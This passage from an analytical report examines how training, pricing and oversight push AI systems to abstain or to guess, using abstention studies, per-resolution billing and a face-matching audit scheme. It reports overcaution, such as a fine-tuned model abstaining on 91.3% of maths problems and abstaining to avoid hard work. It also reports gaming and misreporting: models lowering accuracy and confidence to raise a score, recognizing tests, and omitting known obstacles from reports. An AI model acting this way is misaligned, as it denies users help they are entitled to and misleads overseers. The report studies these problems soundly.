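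Because Che and colleagues built the mixture so that answering every question would lose points, their experiment shows that collapse is possible, not that it is common. TruthRL used a lighter penalty and did not collapse. To prevent collapse, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training, reward both correctness and honest confidence, and apply the threshold only when the model is in use. On the same mixture, this raised the small model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

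Training that makes a model abstain too often would increase production pressure. A manager whose new model refuses easy cases has a good reason to demand more answers, and may switch abstention off altogether.

### Surface cues and hard questions

A model trained to abstain may learn to do so based partly on how a question is worded. Wei and colleagues separately tested comparison questions, which supply the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger. The model fine-tuned on "I don't know" abstained on 18.5% of all CRAG questions but only 5.8% of the comparison questions, and it got 43.7% of those wrong. Without fine-tuning, the model abstained on 10.7% of the comparison questions and got 39.8% wrong. Fine-tuning made abstention more common overall but less common on comparison questions, which suggests that the model learned to respond to wording as well as to its own knowledge.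 TruthRL abstained on 14.6% of the comparison questions and got 16.5% wrong.

Abstention can also become a way to avoid hard work. A difficult problem might take pages of reasoning, while "I don't know" takes a few words and earns a reward of 0. In Wei and colleagues' tests with retrieved documents, the Llama model averaged 52.2% right answers across four question sets when trained with two reward levels and 44.4% when trained with three. Some of the lost right answers were presumably lucky guesses, and others may have been answers to problems the model could have solved, but the totals don't distinguish between them.

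Che and colleagues point out a subtler version of this problem in training that rewards honest confidence but not correctness. On any question where the model has less than an even chance of being right, it can raise its score by answering worse and lowering its stated confidence to match. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, because equal weights, as in the formula above, create very little incentive to improve on questions the model almost always gets wrong.

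Wu and colleagues propose a useful check for over-abstaining, which is to make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right. If it declined 100 questions at a target of 0.75 and gets 80 of them right, it is abstaining too often. In an encouraging result of a similar kind on competition mathematics, He and colleagues found that as they raised the target from low levels, wrong answers fell quickly while the share of right answers hardly changed.

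### New kinds of task

Training on one kind of question can give poor results on another. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without this training, the model solved 83.0% and abstained on 0.7%. The model fine-tuned on "I don't know" answers solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. TruthRL solved 84.6%, abstained on 2.7% and got 12.7% wrong, so it solved about as many problems as the original model but abstained on few of those it could not solve.

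The model that missed its SimpleQA targets by 37 points failed in the opposite way. He and colleagues had trained it on mathematics and on questions that come with passages, whereas SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts. Some of the model's caution did carry over, since under the penalty rule it lost less than half as many points as a model trained only to answer. Yang and colleagues found that decisions to solve or delegate also transferred to new subjects in the cases they tested. An office that moves a trained model from burglary reports to fraud reports should therefore expect some of the habit to carry over, and should measure how much.

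### An order to answer everything

No published test appears to have trained a model to abstain and then told it, in ordinary words, to answer every case. The closest is He and colleagues' test with a target of 0, which they treat as a requirement to answer. With that target, their models trained to abstain got about as many questions right as models trained only to answer. The 4-billion-parameter model trained to abstain got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% for the one trained only to answer. For the 30-billion-parameter models, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

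The model was designed to stop abstaining when the prompt sets a target of 0, and a tenth of the training examples had that target. Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore switch the abstention off. The earlier model that Wu and colleagues trained kept abstaining at a target of 0, but only because it had never learned to respond to targets.

A fixed habit of abstaining, such as TruthRL's, might withstand production pressure better. An operator can add a threshold to withhold more of the model's answers, but can't use one to recover answers the model never gave. To meet a quota for more answers than the model gives, the operator would have to override the habit with an instruction or a required field, or replace the model. A required field may be enough, as it was for GPT-5.5 in Usman's test of compulsory forms.

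Researchers could test the effect of an order to always answer directly by giving several models trained to abstain the same cases with and without the order. They would count the cases where a model abstained without the order but answered with it, and how many of those answers were right. The order would have corrected over-abstention if most were right, and defeated the purpose of the training if most were wrong.

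## Rewarding abstention after deployment

An operator can undo a model's training to abstain without retraining it, simply by rewarding every answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns 0. The operator then adds a bonus of b points for each answer, right or wrong. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − k(1 − p) + b,

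so answering is at least as good as abstaining when

p ≥ (k − b)/(1 + k).

With k at 3 and no bonus, the threshold is 0.75. A bonus of 1 lowers it to 0.50, and a bonus of 3 lowers it to zero. On the ordinary day in the face-matching example, the bonus of 1 would raise the number of wrong names from about 38 to about 148. To restore the threshold to 0.75 while keeping the bonus of 1, the office would have to raise the penalty for a wrong name from 3 to 7.

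After deployment, any bonus, whether money or credit, goes to a supplier or a manager rather than to the model. That person or company can lower the threshold for answering, rewrite the instructions or switch to a model that answers more often. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, tests new models for quality, speed and cost before adopting them. OpenAI says Zendesk also tracks the *resolution rate* of models in use, the share of queries the AI closes without a person. A company that chose models mainly by that rate could unintentionally end up with the ones that guess most.

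### Payment per resolved query

Several suppliers of customer service AI charge for each *resolution*, meaning a query that the AI closes without a person. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin (Sher, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*). Zendesk also charges per resolution, but first has a language model check whether the AI resolved the request (Zendesk, *About automated resolutions for AI agents*).

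| What happens | Does Intercom charge? | Does Zendesk charge? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | Yes | Yes, if the check agrees |
| The customer leaves without replying | Yes | Yes, if the check agrees |
| The AI hands over because it cannot answer | No | No |
| The AI hands over at a step the buyer specified | Yes | No |

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. According to Fin's price page, Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" if a customer writes nothing for 24 hours after an answer, which includes customers who left in frustration. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and 40% of customers who get a wrong answer give up without complaining. Intercom then earns an average of $0.99 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 57 cents, when Fin answers. It earns nothing when Fin admits that it has no answer, so on payment alone, it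 is better for Fin to answer however doubtful the answer is.

Other terms reduce this incentive. Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it charges nothing if Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person. But it charges the full $0.99 for a handover that the buyer has written into a Fin procedure. If a buyer's procedure sends billing disputes to a person, for example, Intercom earns as much from that deferral as from an answer.

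Zendesk's check is a stronger safeguard, but it evaluates only the text of the conversation. It can catch an irrelevant reply, but may miss a plausible false one that nothing in the conversation contradicts. It also skips every conversation that went to a person, so it can't detect an AI that hands off conversations too soon. In a May 2024 comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one customer complained of roughly 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, many of them false, against a monthly allowance of 210. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was, and Zendesk has since revised its terms.

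A resolution rate can also rise without any change in the service. Until May 2026, Zendesk's reported rate included only *verified* resolutions, which had passed the check. Zendesk then added *contained* resolutions, which the AI handled without a person but which lack that confirmation (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). If 1,000 conversations included 450 verified and 150 contained resolutions, the reported rate would rise from 45% to 60%. Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions and shows the two figures separately. But a manager with a target for the combined rate would get credit for the 150 contained resolutions, even though some of those customers may have given up.

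Decagon, another supplier, lets its customers pay per resolution or per conversation. *Pricing the AI Agent Economy* (Jiang, 2024), written by the company's director of product, reports that most choose to pay per conversation. Jiang warns that an upset customer who leaves can count as a success under per-resolution pricing. A per-conversation fee is the same whether the AI answers or abstains, so it removes the bonus for answering, but it doesn't directly reward being right.

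Sierra, another supplier, usually charges nothing for an unresolved conversation. In *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, it argues instead that payment for completed tasks aligns its interests with the buyer's. That is true only if both sides can tell a completed task from an abandoned one. Both companies are promoting their own pricing, and no published study appears to have compared how often the same system abstains under different contracts.

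### When only one task is easy to count

An employer may do better by not paying for output, even when it can count output perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom reached this conclusion in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) while trying to explain why so many jobs pay fixed wages. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can reward only what it can measure.

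Suppose the staff of the face-matching office produce names, which the office can count exactly, and check them, which it can't measure at all. They do some of both without any bonus, and each further unit of effort is harder than the last by a constant amount. If a unit of effort on producing names displaces γ units of checking, the best bonus per unit is

α = V − γQ,

where V is what a unit of producing names is worth to the office and Q is what a unit of checking is worth. If V is 1, Q is 2 and γ is 0.5, the best bonus is zero. Any positive bonus would lose more through missed checks than it gained in names.

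The fusion centers had this problem, because the department set a quota for drafts but left cancelled drafts out of staff appraisals. The theory fits an AI model less well, since a model doesn't get tired or choose how to spend its day, but the people around it do make such choices. A supplier's engineers can spend a month closing more queries or looking for false answers, and payment per resolution rewards them mainly for closing queries.

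Besides fixed pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. The office could let one team raise the number of names and pay a separate team a fixed salary to audit them, since a single team doing both would tend to neglect the audits.

### Why experts guess

Concern for reputation can have the same effect as a bonus. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models an expert who advises a decision-maker on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a policy will work. A competent expert knows the answer if the question is answerable and recognizes when it isn't, while an incompetent expert learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable. Both types want to appear competent, and both can either pick an answer or say "I don't know".

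Suppose half of all experts are competent, a quarter of the questions are answerable, and the decision-maker later finds out which answer was correct. If every expert without an answer said so, an expert who said "I don't know" would have a 43% chance of being competent. A guess would be correct half the time, and the decision-maker would mistake a correct guess for knowledge.

A wrong guess would show only that the expert didn't know the answer, as an honest admission would. Backus and Little assume that competent and incompetent experts behave alike when neither knows the answer, so the decision-maker's estimate would stay at 43%. Guessing would therefore leave the expert with an average reputation of 71%, compared with 43% for honesty, so checking the answers would not discourage guessing.

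Suppose instead that the decision-maker finds out whether the question was answerable, but not which answer was right. If all experts without an answer admit it, those who say "I don't know" to an unanswerable question keep a reputation of 50%, because both kinds of expert would say it. Saying it about an answerable question reveals incompetence. An incompetent expert doesn't know whether the question is answerable, so admitting ignorance gives them an average reputation of 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%.

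An incompetent expert who guesses will look fully competent if the question is answerable, but will be exposed if it isn't, because a competent expert would have declined to answer. Guessing is worth only 25% on average, so honesty is better. But with these numbers, some incompetent experts start to guess when more than a third of questions are answerable, and all of them guess when more than two-thirds are.

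This check is easier to run on an AI system than on a human adviser. A tester can delete a chart from a question, or submit photographs of people who are not on file, and know in advance that no right answer exists. The tester can mix in as many of these cases as needed, but the cases have to look like ordinary work because models sometimes recognize tests.

The argument against checking answers carries over less well. It assumes an expert who cares only about reputation and loses no more from a wrong answer than from admitting ignorance. An office that can charge its supplier k for each wrong name gives the supplier a reason to abstain regardless of reputation. Backus and Little's result therefore matters most when a buyer judges suppliers by a demonstration or a few memorable successes. The result also assumes that anyone who can answer the answerable questions can recognize the unanswerable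 ones, but some capable language models fail to notice that a fact has been deleted, or notice and answer anyway. For an AI system, checking whether questions were answerable therefore measures a skill in addition to the ability to answer them.

### Too many warnings

Heavy penalties for missed problems can produce so many warnings that the serious ones get lost. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that report suspicious transactions to a government agency, which uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. The government fines a bank that fails to report money laundering. If the fine is too high, the bank also reports transactions that are only slightly suspicious to protect itself, and the agency can no longer tell which reports matter.

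The same could happen to flags on photographs. Suppose raising a flag causes the person who raises it 1 unit of trouble, and failing to flag an unusable photograph brings a penalty of F. That person should flag any photograph with more than a 1/F chance of being unusable. Suppose also that among 1,000 photographs, 20 have a 60% chance of being unusable, 80 have a 10% chance, 300 have a 2% chance, and the other 600 have almost no chance.

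| Penalty for a missed flag | Photographs flagged | Unusable ones among them | Found by checking 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 400 | 26 | 6 or 7 |

The heavier penalty leads the system to flag six more unusable photographs. But examiners who have time for only 100 flags, and who can't tell strong flags from weak ones, would find about a third as many unusable photographs as before. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. Ranking the flags by seriousness would also help, because examiners could start with the 100 strongest.

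Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential Bank of Italy data to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to poor reports. The study doesn't refute Takáts, because an inspection is different from a heavier fine, but it suggests that an office could get more useful flags by auditing how staff raise them than by punishing each miss.

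### A measurement scheme

The face-matching office could use these ideas to count honest abstention as work. The estimates below assume two full-time examiners who work a combined 80 hours a week and need six minutes per photograph.

The office would start by auditing abstentions as well as answers. Each week, someone outside the team draws 50 photographs that the program named and 50 on which it abstained, and an examiner judges them without knowing which are which. This takes ten hours. After four weeks the office has 200 of each, enough to estimate the share of wrong answers, or of unjustified abstentions, to within about seven percentage points.

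The examiner first checks answerability by deciding whether the photograph could support a name at all. For photographs that could, the auditors look up the match that the program withheld. If more than 75% of these matches are right, a program with a threshold of 0.75 is abstaining too often. The auditors should draw the cases at random, because the team could game the audit if it chose the sample. They should include some cases whose answers they already know, to catch a hurried examiner who approves every abstention. They should also keep the withheld matches to themselves, because a manager short of names would be tempted to use them.

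The office could then count justified abstentions as completed work. If auditors judge 80% of the sampled abstentions justified, 300 abstentions earn credit for 240 cases. Let j be the share judged justified. Paying the bonus b for each of these cases changes the threshold to

[k − b(1 − j)]/(1 + k).

When k is 3 and b is 1, the threshold is 0.50 if no abstentions earn credit, 0.70 if 80% do, and 0.75 if all do. The office has to pay for 240 cases that produced no name, and staff could collect credit by submitting photographs they know to be unusable. Tracking who submits unusable photographs would expose this. The office also has to keep paying extra for right names. Otherwise, abstaining on everything would be the safest way to earn the bonus.

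A monthly report should give the error rate among the least confident fifth of answers, which is 30% on the ordinary day with a quota of 900. Checking 50 more of these answers each week takes five hours. A manager could lower the rate without improving any answers by adding easy cases. For example, adding 1,000 photographs that the program has a 0.98 chance of getting right would lower it from 30% to about 21%. Also reporting the errors within a fixed range of confidence scores would prevent this.

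Every change to the threshold needs a log entry with the old and new values, the reason and the name of the person who made it. The log should also show the total change since the system started, because four cuts of 0.05 that each look minor take a threshold from 0.80 to 0.60. Someone could also get more names from the system without a log entry by changing the instructions, the form or the model, so the log has to cover those changes too, and record how many of a fixed set of test photographs the system answers before and after each one.

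Finally, anyone who overrides a flag should have to write down why. Mummolo's study of New York police suggests this could work, since officers made fewer stops once they had to justify each one in writing. But if 242 photographs a day carried flags, as in the earlier example with five checks, writing reasons at two minutes each would take about eight hours, so the rule should cover only serious flags, such as an unreadable photograph. Staff could paste the same sentence every time or override a whole list at once, so the software should require a separate reason for each case and auditors should look for repeated wording. Managers may also press developers to remove a flag, which is another reason to track how often each flag is right. Publishing that record would also reveal when staff raise too many flags.

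The audits and the extra checks on doubtful names take 15 hours a week, nearly a fifth of the examiners' time. An office with a backlog would probably cut them first, unless the auditors have their own budget. No published trial appears to have tested such a scheme, and each part could fail in ways these examples don't cover.

### Developers' written rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should handle uncertainty, and these rules limit what operators, the businesses that build products on the models, can demand. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. It says Claude should treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer, but whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

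Anthropic also says that if Claude does only part of a task, it should make clear where the work falls short instead of passing off a weaker result as its best. If Claude can't see a way to do a task as specified, Anthropic would much rather it report this than bypass a safeguard. Honesty generally takes priority when it conflicts with helpfulness, because Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* treats honesty as part of ethics and ranks ethics above helpfulness.

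OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override root-level rules in a conversation, but users and developers (the businesses that Anthropic calls operators) can change many of the defaults below them. In the February 2025 version, the advice to express uncertainty was only a guideline, the weakest level, as Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. An operator could therefore tell a model not to express uncertainty, as long as this broke no stronger rule.

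OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the document that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises. In October, OpenAI reorganized its guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency, and dropped most of its detailed style advice, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Anthropic's rules have probably given operators less room than OpenAI's to suppress an abstention, but these revisions may have narrowed the difference.

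A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. The GPT-6.2 models came out three months after OpenAI added the section on limits, and they still leave some known obstacles out of their reports. Even a model that follows the rules may have no place to record uncertainty, as Usman's test of compulsory forms showed.

### If customers prefer a system that always answers

A supplier that rewards abstention may lose customers to one that always answers. User preferences influence developers. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the default thinking time for GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster responses. In March, it responded to user feedback by changing GPT-5.3 Instant to cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing. The company said that the March update also made answers more accurate, and a developer can remove needless caveats without hiding real doubt. Neither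 change shows that pressure from users led to more guessing.

Users who dislike a reply may still keep the product. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people disliked refusals but did not rate the whole system significantly worse because of them.

Businesses also pay for their AI's mistakes. Suppose one system answers all of 100 queries and gets 20 wrong, while another answers 80, gets four wrong and passes the other 20 to a person, who handles them correctly. The second system makes 16 fewer errors but requires 20 human replies. If a human reply costs $5, the second system is cheaper whenever an error costs more than $6.25. When errors cost less than that, the system that always answers is the better purchase.

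Some suppliers seem to think buyers care about the difference. In May 2026, Zendesk criticized companies that put deflecting customers ahead of solving their problems, and promised to charge only for resolutions that a separate AI model had confirmed. This is marketing, but it presents fewer billable resolutions as an advantage. Buyers still can't compare suppliers by their published rates because, as Zendesk points out, definitions of "resolution" vary widely. A buyer could instead give each system the same test queries, including some with no answer.

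Competition offers much less protection when errors harm someone other than the buyer. A police force gains from a correct lead, while a wrong name may put an innocent person in a cell. If the force counts only its own wasted time, it may set k at 1, which means a threshold of 0.50 even without a bonus. It would then prefer the supplier that returns more names, and better measurement would not change that preference. A law could set a minimum threshold for every supplier, or courts could award damages large enough to raise the force's own k to 3 and its threshold to 0.75.
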